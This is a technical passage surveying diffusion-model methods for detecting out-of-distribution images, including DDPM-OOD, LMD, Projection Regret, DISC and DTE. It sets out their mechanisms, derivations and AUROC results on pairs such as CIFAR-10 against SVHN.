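Goodier and Campbell tested on 1,000 random images from each test set and reported these AUROCs:

| Pair | Total loss M_T | k/T = 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 1/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST against MNIST | 0.784 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
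| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.941 | 0.964 | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.960 | 0.947 |

The first row matches what the crossing curves predict. MNIST has a small loss at the noise levels where the formula treats loss as a sign of normal data and a large loss where it treats loss as a sign of OOD data, and the separation is perfect for any threshold up to T/3. In the second row, the correction adds at most 0.023 to the AUROC. With 1,000 images on each side, an AUROC near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.005, so the thresholds hardly differ on this pair. Goodier and Campbell's main results use the best threshold for each pair, which requires knowing the OOD set, but this matters little here because k/T = 1/3 gives AUROCs of 1.000 and 0.958.

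### The AUROC of 0.941 for the total loss

Goodier and Campbell call the total loss a "surprisingly good" detector on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The result is more surprising than they suggest, because Heng and colleagues measured 0.091 with a diffusion model's ELBO on the same pair of datasets.

The two numbers measure slightly different things. Goodier and Campbell call M_T the ELBO, but the ELBO is a sum of squared errors whose weights are largest at the lowest noise levels, while M_T is a sum of absolute errors whose weights increase with the noise. Changing the weights can change a ranking, as in the example of the pullover and the digit.

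The plot and the text that discusses it both give SVHN a lower loss than CIFAR-10 at every noise level. If that is right, SVHN also has the lower weighted average, because all the weights in M_T are positive. On their conference poster, Goodier and Campbell write that CIFAR-10 has the larger negative log-likelihood whether it is the in-distribution or the OOD set. A detector that flags high loss should then do worse than chance when CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution set and SVHN is the OOD set. The averages could mislead only if a few CIFAR-10 images had enormous losses, which is unlikely because the loss is an absolute error in predicted noise.

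A reversed sign would explain the figure. If the AUROC of 0.941 belongs to the rule "flag the images with the lowest loss", the ordinary rule has an AUROC of 1 − 0.941 = 0.059, close to the 0.091 of Heng and colleagues and to Glow's 0.075. The mistake would be easy to make because a low CCLR indicates OOD, whereas a low M_T indicates in-distribution. Code that applied the CCLR's convention to both columns of the table would reverse the AUROCs in the M_T column. Correcting the sign would also change the 0.784 for FashionMNIST against MNIST to 0.216, an inversion like Glow's on that pair.

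This remains an inference, because the paper doesn't discuss the conflict between its plots and its table. An outsider would have to repeat the experiment to check it, since the paper names the public library used to build its models but no released code for the detector. The plots could also be wrong, but this is less likely, since the caption, text and poster all agree with each other and with other groups' results.

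This question doesn't change the CCLR's figures, but it does affect how to interpret them. If the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is widest at low noise, where complexity matters most, then SVHN's low-noise loss makes its CCLR low, and the detector is mostly flagging simple images. That would explain why the entries in the second row of the table are nearly identical, with 0.941 for "low total loss" and 0.947 to 0.964 for the ratio. It would also imply that a model trained on SVHN should give CIFAR-10 images a high CCLR and treat them as normal. Goodier and Campbell plot the losses for SVHN against CIFAR-10 but don't report the AUROC, which would show whether the correction removes the effect of complexity or only reverses it.

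Simplicity can also lower the loss at high noise levels. In the earlier example with two Gaussians, where the OOD data have half the spread of the in-distribution data, the ideal denoiser's loss is lower on OOD inputs at every level. With Goodier and Campbell's weights and noise schedule, the average gap is about 0.04 per pixel value in the lower half of the levels and 0.12 in the upper half. The CCLR with k/T = 1/2 is therefore higher for the OOD data and ranks them as more normal than the in-distribution data. Washed-out photographs, which have low contrast at every scale, may be a realistic example.

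### A vector of statistics in place of one number

The FashionMNIST curves suggest keeping the errors at all noise levels instead of reducing them to a difference. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann et al., 2026) does this with a method called DISC, first released in October 2025. It is meant to distinguish types of shift as well as detect them, because a corrupted photograph may need cleaning, while an unknown animal may require retraining.

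DISC adds noise to the input at 20 levels for CIFAR-10 models and 10 for ImageNet models, denoises it at each level, and compares the images before and after denoising. The comparisons include mean squared error, LPIPS (a distance between the features of a pretrained network), SSIM (which compares brightness, contrast and texture in small windows), and histograms of texture and frequency. DISC also measures how stable the network's internal representation is under small perturbations. It combines the numbers from all levels into one vector. To detect OOD images, Jaziri and colleagues fit an isolation forest to the vectors of in-distribution images. This algorithm splits the data at random and treats points that a few splits can isolate as anomalies. To identify the kind of shift, they either cluster the vectors of OOD images without labels or train a small classifier on labelled examples.

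They support the design with a proof. For almost any detection score, they construct two different OOD distributions whose scores are distributed exactly like those of in-distribution data, by moving probability between inputs that share the same score. No threshold on the score can detect either distribution. The argument is correct, but it also applies to a vector of statistics, as long as different images can share the same vector. A longer vector leaves fewer such images, and experiments are needed to determine whether it leaves few enough.

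With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set, the OOD sets were adversarially perturbed CIFAR-10 images, mirrored CIFAR-10 images, images with a black patch, photographs of butterflies, and MNIST. DISC reached an average AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.753 for a diffusion model using squared error alone. The best classifier-based detector, which measures distances between the classifier's features, reached 0.842. DISC's clusters matched the true kind of shift for 51% of the OOD images, and the supervised classifier was right for 71%, compared with 20% for guessing among the five kinds. The same supervised classifier was right for 70.8% when given the scores of ten classifier-based detectors instead.

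DISC's advantage is clearer with ImageNet as the in-distribution set. It identified 62% of shifts with supervision, compared with 34% for the ten detectors combined, although the paper's tables give values between 61% and 72% for what appears to be the same quantity. Its average AUROC was 0.74, against 0.65 for the best of the others. Results varied widely across test sets, with an AUROC of 0.989 on MNIST and 0.939 on butterflies, but only 0.557 on ImageNet photographs with added corruptions and 0.507 on mirrored ones. The test sets don't include SVHN, so these results don't show how DISC handles the case where the likelihood fails.

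Jaziri and colleagues also tried restricting the vector to fewer noise levels. On ImageNet, the full range gave 49.1% accuracy with clustering and 60.6% with supervision, while the best single level gave 47.5% and 56.8%. Comparing the images in several ways contributed more to accuracy than using several noise levels. With all the levels, clustering reached only 33% on squared error alone and 28% on LPIPS alone.

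### Estimating how noisy an input looks

*On Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (Livernoche, Jain and colleagues, 2023) uses the noise levels without any denoising. Its method, diffusion time estimation (DTE), trains a network to estimate how much noise has been added to a training example. At test time the network receives the input with no noise added. An anomaly lies some way from the training data, as a noised example does, so the network should assign it a high noise level.

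The mathematics of this is simple if the training set is a single point and noising only adds Gaussian noise of variance σ². For an input at distance r from that point in d dimensions, with every variance equally likely beforehand, the probability of each variance is

p(σ² | x) ∝ σ^(−d) · exp(−r² / 2σ²),

an inverse Gamma distribution that peaks at σ² = r²/d. The most probable noise variance is the squared distance per dimension. For a whole training set one has to sum over its points, but the nearest point dominates when the noise is weak, so r becomes the distance to the nearest training example. Livernoche and colleagues found that averaging the squared distances to several neighbours works better in practice. The result ranks inputs exactly as the classical k-nearest-neighbours method does, if that method also averages over the neighbours. DTE's network is in effect a fast approximation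 to a search through the training set.

The version that performed best sorts 300 noise levels into seven bins and trains a small network to predict the bin. The detection score is the expected bin number, between 0 and 6. The most probable bin would be a poor score because it is usually the first bin, even for anomalies. Scoring an input takes one function evaluation, whereas a DDPM that reconstructs the input must run the reverse process, which started from level 250 of 1,000 in the paper's experiments.

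Livernoche and colleagues tested DTE on the 57 datasets of ADBench, an anomaly-detection benchmark. Forty-seven are tables from fields such as medicine and finance, and the other ten are features that pretrained networks extracted from images or text. When trained on normal examples only, DTE had a higher average AUROC than every other method except k-nearest neighbours, the method it approximates. It also beat the reconstruction-based DDPM and was orders of magnitude faster. When the training data contained unlabelled anomalies, DTE was competitive but not ahead. Jaziri and colleagues tested DISC on a selection of the same tables, where it had an average AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.850 when the same isolation forest used squared error alone.

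DTE assumes that anomalies are far from the training data, and simple images can violate this assumption. In the example with two Gaussians, the squared distance from an in-distribution test input to a random training example is about 3,072 · (1 + 1) = 6,144. For an OOD input it is about 3,072 · (0.25 + 1) = 3,840. Searching 50,000 training examples for the nearest one lowers both figures by about a tenth and doesn't change their order. The OOD input is closer, so an accurate estimator estimates less noise in it and ranks it as more normal. ADBench's image datasets don't test for this, because they contain 512 features per image instead of pixels, and the SVHN task separates one digit from the others. Livernoche and colleagues compared features with pixels on CIFAR-10, MNIST and a set of photographs of defective objects, and DTE, the DDPM and k-nearest neighbours all worked better on features.

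## Reconstruction from many noise levels: DDPM-OOD

Reconstruction is an older route to anomaly detection than the denoising loss. A model that has learned to restore in-distribution images should restore unfamiliar ones badly, so the distance between an input and its restored version can serve as a detection score. In a diffusion model the two are closely related. If the denoiser makes a single pass over a noisy image, rearranging the noising formula gives

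‖x̂_0 − x_0‖² = ((1 − ᾱ_t) / ᾱ_t) · ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖².

At a fixed noise level, the one-pass reconstruction error therefore ranks images exactly as the squared error in the predicted noise does. In *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022) run the whole denoising process instead of a single pass, and compare the input with the result through a pretrained network as well as pixel by pixel. Later papers call the method DDPM-OOD. It reaches an AUROC of 0.979 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and the pretrained network accounts for its success on this pair.

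### The fixed bottleneck of an autoencoder

Before diffusion models, reconstruction methods usually used an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. This layer, an information bottleneck, can't hold a whole image, so the network has to learn what its training images have in common and fill in the rest. A different kind of image should then come out distorted.

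If the bottleneck is too narrow, the network reconstructs even in-distribution images poorly, and if it is too wide, the network learns to copy any input. Graham and colleagues tried several widths and found none that suited every pair of datasets. Narrowing a plain autoencoder raised its AUROC for FashionMNIST against MNIST from 0.750 to 0.951, but lowered it for CIFAR-10 against CelebA from 0.753 to 0.664. A similar change to a variant that rebuilds images from a bank of stored patterns raised its AUROC from 0.569 to 0.915 on the first pair, but lowered it from 0.986 to 0.893 on SVHN against CIFAR-10. The width therefore can't be chosen well without knowing what the OOD inputs will look like.

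A narrow layer also doesn't stop an autoencoder from perfectly reconstructing some anomalies far from the normal data, as Bouman and Heskes (2025) show in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*. For example, a linear autoencoder with a layer of k units projects its input onto a k-dimensional plane through the training data. It returns any point on that plane unchanged, however far the point is from the training examples.

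### Noise as a bottleneck set at test time

A denoiser can't simply copy its input, because the input is corrupted. The noise serves the same purpose as an autoencoder's narrow layer, and the user can choose how much to add. Dieleman (2022), in *Diffusion models are autoencoders*, points out that diffusion models are trained on the same task as denoising autoencoders, an old type of network that learns to undo corruption. A diffusion model differs in that one network handles every noise level and its layers need no bottleneck.

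It is possible to put a number on how much the noise lets through. If pixel values lie between −1 and 1, Shannon's formula for a noisy channel limits what x_t can reveal about x_0 to

½ · log₂( 1 / (1 − ᾱ_t) ) bits per pixel value.

With the original DDPM schedule, this limit is about 1.6 bits per dimension at t = 100, 0.06 bits at t = 500 and 0.00003 bits at t = 1000. For a whole CIFAR-sized image, that is about 5,000 bits, 180 bits and less than a tenth of a bit. A single trained model therefore provides bottlenecks of every width, from one that keeps nearly all of the image's information to one that keeps almost none.

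Dieleman observes that higher noise leaves only larger features visible, even though the noise is added to each pixel independently, because it averages out over a large feature's many pixels. Suppose a patch is one unit brighter than its surroundings and the noise has a standard deviation of 4. Averaging over a patch of 16 × 16 pixels reduces the noise to 0.25, so the patch stands out by four standard deviations. Averaging over 2 × 2 pixels reduces it only to 2, so the patch stands out by just half a standard deviation and is lost in the noise.

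Adding noise also addresses the linear autoencoder's failure. If the training data and the noise both have variance 1 in some direction, the ideal denoiser for Gaussian data halves its input. It reconstructs an outlier at 10 as about 5, with a squared error of about 25, whereas a linear autoencoder that kept that direction would return 10. The error therefore grows with distance from the centre of the data.

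### From one image to one detection score

Graham and colleagues trained a DDPM with 1,000 noise levels on each in-distribution dataset. To score an input, their method

1. adds noise to it at 100 levels, evenly spaced from t = 10 to t = 1000;
2. denoises each of the 100 noisy versions all the way back to a clean image;
3. measures how far each result is from the input, once by mean squared error (MSE) over the pixels and once by LPIPS;
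4. converts each of the 200 distances into a Z-score and averages them.

*AEROBLADE* (2024), a paper on recognising AI-generated pictures, describes how to compute LPIPS with VGG16, a common choice of pretrained classification network. Both images go through the network, and LPIPS compares their activations at five layers. At each layer, it scales the channels by learned weights and averages the difference between the two sets of activations over the positions in the image. The LPIPS distance is the sum over the layers. Graham and colleagues use AlexNet, a smaller network, instead. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) collected human judgements of which images look alike and found that distances of this kind matched them far better than pixel error or other classic measures.

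The Z-scores put the 200 distances on a common scale. A reconstruction from t = 990 is always far from its input and one from t = 10 is always close, so a plain average would mostly reflect the noisiest levels. For each level and each measure, the method computes the mean and standard deviation of the distance on held-out in-distribution images. If the held-out MSE at some level has a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.002, an input with an MSE of 0.014 gets a Z-score of 2 there. The method then averages the Z-scores into a detection score, with higher scores being more suspicious. An OOD image that the model restores unusually well gets negative Z-scores, which lower its detection score.

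Graham and colleagues also tried fitting a one-class support vector machine or a mixture of Gaussians to the Z-scores of held-out images. Both can flag an unusual pattern in any direction, but neither had a higher AUROC than the plain average on any of the 15 pairs. On CIFAR-10 against CelebA, they reached 0.568 and 0.558, compared with 0.685 for the average. The group suspects the more flexible methods overfitted noisy signals.

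### What it costs

Denoising from level t one level at a time takes t passes through the network, so the 100 reconstructions would need 10 + 20 + … + 1000 = 50,500 passes. A faster sampler, PLMS, covers the whole range in 100 steps. The reconstructions then need 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 passes, about as many as generating five images with the original sampler.

Using every fourth starting point leaves 25 reconstructions and 1,225 evaluations, and reduces the AUROC by only 0.006 on average. With 13 reconstructions and 637 evaluations, the average reduction is 0.015. Using far fewer is risky, since with two reconstructions the AUROC for FashionMNIST against MNIST drops from 0.974 to 0.390.

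The steps within one reconstruction must run in order, but the reconstructions can run in parallel, so with enough memory they take only as long as the longest one. Even so, Graham and colleagues consider the method better suited to medical imaging, where a delay of minutes is acceptable, than to self-driving cars.

### Results on fifteen pairs

The test covers four in-distribution datasets. Besides the usual pairs, it compares each dataset with copies of its own images flipped vertically or horizontally. The table gives AUROCs for five detectors that Graham and colleagues trained or ran themselves. The column for a single start at t = 250 uses the setting of AnoDDPM, a detector for abnormalities in medical scans. The last row gives the unweighted mean of each column.

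| Pair | Autoencoder, MSE | Diffusion, start at t = 250, MSE | Diffusion, 100 starts, MSE | Diffusion, 100 starts, LPIPS | DDPM-OOD (both measures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST against MNIST | 0.750 | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.974 |
| FashionMNIST against vertical flips | 0.590 | 0.810 | 0.836 | 0.815 | 0.886 |
| FashionMNIST against horizontal flips | 0.504 | 0.642 | 0.638 | 0.616 | 0.651 |
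| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.032 | 0.378 | 0.402 | 0.985 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.753 | 0.602 | 0.703 | 0.505 | 0.685 |
| CIFAR-10 against vertical flips | 0.501 | 0.542 | 0.572 | 0.586 | 0.632 |
| CIFAR-10 against horizontal flips | 0.499 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.503 | 0.505 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.421 | 0.802 | 0.863 | 0.983 | 0.990 |
| CelebA against SVHN | 0.027 | 0.673 | 0.775 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
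| CelebA against vertical flips | 0.532 | 0.781 | 0.865 | 0.876 | 0.933 |
| CelebA against horizontal flips | 0.499 | 0.494 | 0.502 | 0.502 | 0.503 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.994 | 0.904 | 0.973 | 0.923 | 0.990 |
| SVHN against CelebA | 0.999 | 0.942 | 0.997 | 0.875 | 0.996 |
| SVHN against vertical flips | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.588 | 0.534 | 0.582 |
| SVHN against horizontal flips | 0.499 | 0.527 | 0.608 | 0.560 | 0.616 |
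| Average | 0.540 | 0.668 | 0.717 | 0.748 | 0.795 |

DDPM-OOD works on the pairs where likelihoods fail. The strongest baseline was density-of-states estimation (DoSE), which trains a one-class classifier on a Glow model's likelihood and its two component terms. DDPM-OOD beat DoSE on 13 of the 15 pairs, though by less than 0.01 on four of them. The largest gains were on CelebA against vertical flips (0.933 vs. 0.696) and FashionMNIST against vertical flips (0.886 vs. 0.671).

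Flipped images are a useful test because flipping changes only the arrangement of an image and preserves its colours, contrast and texture statistics. But some of these pairs hardly deserve to count as OOD. A mirrored photograph of a horse or a face is as plausible as the original, so an AUROC of 0.505 on CIFAR-10 against horizontal flips is what a good detector should produce. Turning horses and trucks upside down is a real change, so the 0.632 against vertical flips is a weak result. House numbers are perhaps the clearest case, since a mirrored 2 or 7 isn't a digit, yet the detector reaches only 0.616. Someone who knows the digits would do better, even though 0, 1 and 8 look much the same when mirrored.

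The other weak result is 0.685, for CIFAR-10 against CelebA. A detector screening inputs to a classifier of animals and vehicles would miss many faces.

### Pixel error alone still prefers house numbers

The improvement comes mainly from replacing MSE with LPIPS. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, pixel error over all 100 starting points gives 0.402, which is worse than chance, while LPIPS gives 0.985. Averaging over many noise levels did little for this pair, as a single start at t = 250 already gave 0.378. The plain autoencoder gives 0.032, as inverted as any likelihood, so the diffusion model does better but doesn't fix the SVHN problem in pixel space.

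Using 100 starting levels instead of one raises the average AUROC over the 15 pairs from 0.668 to 0.717, and adding LPIPS raises it to 0.795. With pixel error alone, DDPM-OOD would only have matched DoSE, which averages 0.718. The comparison with the autoencoders is also uneven, because Graham and colleagues don't score any of them with LPIPS. Doing so would show how much of the result on SVHN depends on diffusion.

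A pretrained network probably helps so much here because house numbers consist largely of smooth areas, where even a wrong restoration differs little from the original in brightness. A classification network responds to edges, strokes and textures, so it probably detects that the digit has turned into something else even though the pixel values have barely changed.

The detector needs no labels for its own data, but the features behind LPIPS usually come from a classifier trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, which include many animals and vehicles. These features may work less well on tissue samples or radar images. The labels may not be necessary, though, since Zhang and colleagues found that networks trained without labels also produce features that agree with human judgements of image similarity.

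Neither measure is reliable alone. LPIPS is at chance on CIFAR-10 against CelebA (0.505), where pixel error reaches 0.703, and it trails pixel error by 0.122 on SVHN against CelebA. Their average beats both, or comes close to the better one, on every pair. The combination can still fail on SVHN. Javid and colleagues later re-ran it and got 0.944 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but only 0.208 against SVHN when the model was trained on ImageNet.

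### Why pixel error can invert

The decomposition that Javid and colleagues prove for denoising errors applies directly to reconstruction, and its proof is short. Let D_p be the ideal denoiser for the in-distribution data and D_q the ideal denoiser for the OOD data. For a clean OOD image x, the error of D_p on a noisy version of x splits into

x − D_p = (x − D_q) + (D_q − D_p).

Squaring this gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because D_q is the average of all the clean OOD images that could have led to the noisy one. So the mean error of D_p on OOD images is the mean error of D_q plus the mean squared distance between the two denoisers' outputs. Subtracting the mean error of D_p on in-distribution images leaves the two terms described earlier, the denoisability gap and the mismatch. Pixel error inverts, meaning it is lower on OOD images than on in-distribution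 ones, when the gap is negative and larger in magnitude than the mismatch.

In the Gaussian example, the OOD data, with half the spread, had the lower error at noise variance 1 (0.3125 per dimension against 0.5). Other noise levels don't help. For in-distribution data of variance 1 and noise of variance s, the ideal denoiser divides a noisy value by 1 + s, and its mean squared error on data of variance v is

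(s² · v + s) / (1 + s)².

The gap between v = 0.25 and v = 1 is then −0.75 · (s / (1 + s))², which is negative for every s and approaches −0.75 as the noise grows. The shrinkage that exposes an outlier at 10 also gives lower errors to inputs closer to the centre than the training data. Averaging over 100 noise levels does not correct this, because the gap has the wrong sign at every level.

DDPM-OOD uses more than one denoising pass, which changes the reconstruction errors, but in-distribution data still has the higher error. The PLMS sampler follows a deterministic path from the noisy image, and for the in-distribution Gaussian an exact path ends at the noisy value divided by √(1 + s). At s = 1, the mean squared error per dimension is 0.586 for in-distribution data and 0.521 for OOD data. Averaged over 3,072 dimensions, these errors vary little between images, so the AUROC at that level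 is below 0.001.

The decomposition rules out inversion for flipped images. Flipping only rearranges the pixels, and the noise treats all pixels alike, so a flipped dataset is exactly as hard to denoise as the original. The denoisability gap is zero and only the mismatch remains, so an ideal denoiser can't have a lower average error on flipped images than on the originals. Results from the trained networks are consistent with this, with pixel error over 100 starts reaching an AUROC of at least 0.502 on all eight flipped pairs. It matches or beats LPIPS on six of them. When two datasets are equally hard to denoise, pixel error is a sound signal, although often a weak one.

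Image simplicity distorts the scores most when there is little noise. Javid and colleagues scored images by pixel error after a single pass at five levels from t = 10 to t = 150, as one component of a larger detector. This component had an AUROC of 0.148 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.122 for CIFAR-100 against SVHN. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Graham's reconstructions, which cover the whole range, gave 0.402, and a single start at t = 500 gave 0.510. Moderate noise therefore weakens the inversion, but detection is still near chance, and a start at t = 500 also reduces the AUROC for SVHN against CIFAR-10 from 0.904 to 0.748.

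### What the noisiest levels measure

Graham and colleagues looked at the pictures that a model trained on SVHN produces. House numbers stay recognisable when denoising starts anywhere up to about t = 500 or 600. Photographs and faces begin to change from t = 100, and by t = 400 almost nothing of them is left. Above about t = 700 the input has hardly any influence, and the output is practically a newly generated house number. The group concluded that the upper levels add little and could perhaps go. To check this, they lowered the highest starting level, keeping the spacing between starts the same:

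| Highest start | Function evaluations | FashionMNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CelebA | SVHN against vertical flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 5,050 | 0.974 | 0.979 | 0.685 | 0.582 |
| 800 | 3,240 | 0.972 | 0.967 | 0.625 | 0.602 |
| 600 | 1,830 | 0.966 | 0.950 | 0.563 | 0.620 |
| 400 | 820 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.505 | 0.636 |
| 200 | 210 | 0.697 | 0.908 | 0.456 | 0.627 |

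On average, no lower maximum noise level beat the full range, though with a small computing budget it was better to reconstruct from the lower levels. The averages hide a surprising drop in the AUROC for CelebA, which falls steadily as the upper levels are removed. Without them the detector does no better than chance, even though the model isn't reconstructing the face at all at those levels.

This is probably because the distance between the input and its reconstruction is informative even when the reconstruction retains nothing of the input. If the output is an unrelated picture of the CIFAR-10 kind, its distance from the input measures how far the input is from such pictures in general. Javid and colleagues derive the limit for an ideal denoiser, which at full noise can only return the average training image. The gap between the average errors on OOD and in-distribution images then equals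 the difference between the total pixel variances of the two datasets, plus the squared distance between their average images. A dataset with strong contrast or unusual overall colours therefore has a high error at full noise, which may be what happens with faces. House numbers have less pixel variance than CIFAR-10 images and nearly the same average image, so their pixel error should be lower at full noise too, and only LPIPS can compensate for this.

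For flipped house numbers, by contrast, removing the highest noise levels raises the AUROC from 0.582 to 0.636. Flipping leaves the variance unchanged and barely changes the average image, so the noisiest levels only add random variation to the score. The best range of levels therefore depends on the kind of OOD input. Averaging over all levels avoids having to know the kind in advance, but loses some accuracy on each. Large features survive more noise, so Graham and colleagues expect the useful range to extend to higher noise levels for larger images, such as the medical scans on which their method did best.

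## Reconstruction by inpainting and by projection: LMD and Projection Regret

DDPM-OOD hides part of an image's information under noise, restores the image, and measures how far the result is from the original. Two detectors from 2023 each change one part of this method. Lift, Map, Detect (LMD) replaces the noise with a mask, and Projection Regret corrects the distance for the image's background. Both reach an AUROC of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but Projection Regret does much better than LMD on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

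### Masking half the image

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*, start from the idea that a diffusion model pulls any damaged image towards its own training data. If the original came from the same source, the repaired image should land near it. LMD does the damage with a mask and has the model fill the gap, a task known as inpainting. An ordinary DDPM can do this without retraining. The algorithm starts from pure noise and repeats two operations at each level t:

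1. denoise the whole picture from level t to level t − 1;
2. overwrite the visible region with the original image, noised to level t − 1.

The visible pixels therefore guide every step, and the filled-in region should be consistent with them. The mask is an 8 × 8 checkerboard that hides every other square, and each square is 4 pixels wide on a CIFAR-sized image. LMD makes ten attempts, swapping the hidden and visible squares each time, and the detection score is the median LPIPS distance between the input and the ten results. Heng and colleagues estimate that this takes about 10,000 function evaluations per image, or 1,000 per attempt. Liu and colleagues concede that LMD is too slow for real-time use.

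Strong noise corrupts every pixel and leaves mostly the layout, whereas a mask removes half of the pixels and leaves the rest intact, including their texture. So DDPM-OOD tests whether the model can supply the right detail for a given layout, while LMD tests whether it can continue detail that is already visible.

Replacing the mask with noise made little difference on the pairs that Liu and colleagues tried. They added noise up to t = 500 and still took the median over ten attempts. The AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.976 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, from 0.992 to 0.941 for FashionMNIST against MNIST, and from 0.607 to 0.600 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

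The mask must leave enough context, though, because the reconstruction of a fully masked image is unrelated to the input. On MNIST against KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), a single square over the central quarter of the image gave an AUROC of 0.479. Checkerboards gave 0.923 with 4 × 4 squares, 0.984 with 8 × 8 and 0.997 with 16 × 16. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, every mask scored between 0.978 and 0.992.

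### What LMD detects

The table compares LMD with three of the paper's seven baselines. The likelihood comes from the diffusion model, and the complexity-corrected version subtracts the image's compressed PNG size. The pretrained-feature detector uses SimCLRv2, a network trained on photographs without labels, and measures how far an input's features lie from the training set's average.

| Pair | Likelihood | Complexity-corrected | Pretrained features | LMD |
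|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.568 | 0.806 | 0.607 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.180 | 0.870 | 0.888 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.495 | 0.468 | 0.543 | 0.568 |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 0.193 | 0.792 | 0.776 | 0.985 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.974 | 0.973 | 0.999 | 0.914 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-100 | 0.970 | 0.976 | 0.999 | 0.876 |
| MNIST against KMNIST | 0.948 | 0.903 | 0.887 | 0.984 |
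| MNIST against FashionMNIST | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| KMNIST against MNIST | 0.152 | 0.951 | 0.582 | 0.978 |
| KMNIST against FashionMNIST | 0.833 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| FashionMNIST against MNIST | 0.172 | 0.912 | 0.647 | 0.992 |
| FashionMNIST against KMNIST | 0.542 | 0.584 | 0.730 | 0.990 |
| Average | 0.581 | 0.833 | 0.821 | 0.907 |

The likelihood column also bears on the earlier disagreement about how badly a diffusion model's likelihood performs. Its values are below 0.2 when SVHN is the OOD set and above 0.97 when it is the training set, which matches the pattern in Heng and colleagues' results rather than the nearly flat figures of Javid and colleagues.

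LMD also works on larger images. Liu and colleagues tested it on 100 celebrity portraits and 100 ImageNet photographs at 256 × 256 pixels, using a model trained on a separate collection of faces. With one reconstruction per image, LMD reached an AUROC of 0.991.

LMD does worst on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, at 0.607, and on the two pairs with SVHN as the training set, where even the raw likelihood beats it. *Projection Regret*, described below, shows the SVHN images that LMD ranks as most anomalous. In some of them, the mask hides so much of the digit that the model paints in a different one, which makes a normal house number look anomalous. For CIFAR-100, *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) attributes the weak result to images that share so much visual structure with CIFAR-10 that the inpainting succeeds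 and the distance stays small.

### Subtracting the background

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023) designed *Projection Regret* to solve the problem of shared structure, specifically for OOD images whose backgrounds resemble those of the training set. (This is a different group from the Choi and colleagues who tested Glow.)

It needs a fast way to reconstruct an image, and a consistency model provides one. All the points on one path of the probability-flow ODE lead back to the same clean image, and a consistency model f learns to jump there from any of them in one function evaluation. The projection of an image x at noise level t is

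Π_t(x, z) = f(x + t·z, t),

where z is standard Gaussian noise. At an intermediate noise level, t ≈ 1.09 on a scale that runs to 80, the object changes into something from the training set while the background stays nearly the same. The average distance between an image and its projections, S(x, t) = E_z d(x, Π_t(x, z)) with LPIPS as d, is already a usable detection score.

It fails when the background fills most of the picture. Choi, Lee and colleagues give the example of a model trained on churches and a photograph of a bridge. The projection does turn the bridge into a church, but over such a small area that the LPIPS distance is lower than for a real church. Their remedy is to project the projection as well:

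S_PR(x) = S(x, t_β) − E_z[ S(Π_{t_α}(x, z), t_β) ].

The projected image already shows a church, so projecting it again should change only the background. Suppose the bridge has a distance of 0.20, of which 0.15 comes from the background, and a real church has a distance of 0.22, all from the background. The church ranks as more unusual by distance alone. Subtracting the background's contribution leaves 0.05 for the bridge and 0 for the church.

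With a perfect model, the subtraction also makes the average score of in-distribution images exactly zero, whatever the distance function. If x comes from the training distribution, noising it and mapping it back gives another sample from that distribution, so the two terms have the same average. This isn't guaranteed for OOD images, and whether their scores are positive depends on the distance function.

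Projection Regret chooses its noise levels without OOD examples, by finding the settings that best separate training images from rotated copies. It then sums the scores over several pairs (t_α, t_β) near the best one. The table compares the result with LMD run on the same kind of consistency model. LSUN consists of photographs of scenes, and the OOD sets exclude overlapping categories and resizing artefacts.

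| Pair | LMD | Projection Regret |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.979 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.620 | 0.775 |
| CIFAR-10 against LSUN | 0.734 | 0.837 |
| CIFAR-10 against ImageNet | 0.686 | 0.814 |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 0.968 | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.573 | 0.577 |
| CIFAR-100 against LSUN | 0.678 | 0.682 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.832 | 0.995 |
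| SVHN against CIFAR-100 | 0.792 | 0.993 |

Most of the gain on near-OOD pairs comes from subtracting the second distance. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the plain projection distance gives 0.667, subtracting the second distance at one pair of noise levels gives 0.760, and summing over eight pairs gives 0.775. On coloured MNIST, where the OOD images show different digits on the same coloured backgrounds, the method reached 0.990, compared with 0.867 for an earlier detector that uses labels.

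The gain almost disappears when CIFAR-100 is the training set. Most CIFAR-10 animals may already be plausible under a model trained on a hundred varied classes, so the projection would have nothing to correct. The paper doesn't discuss this case.

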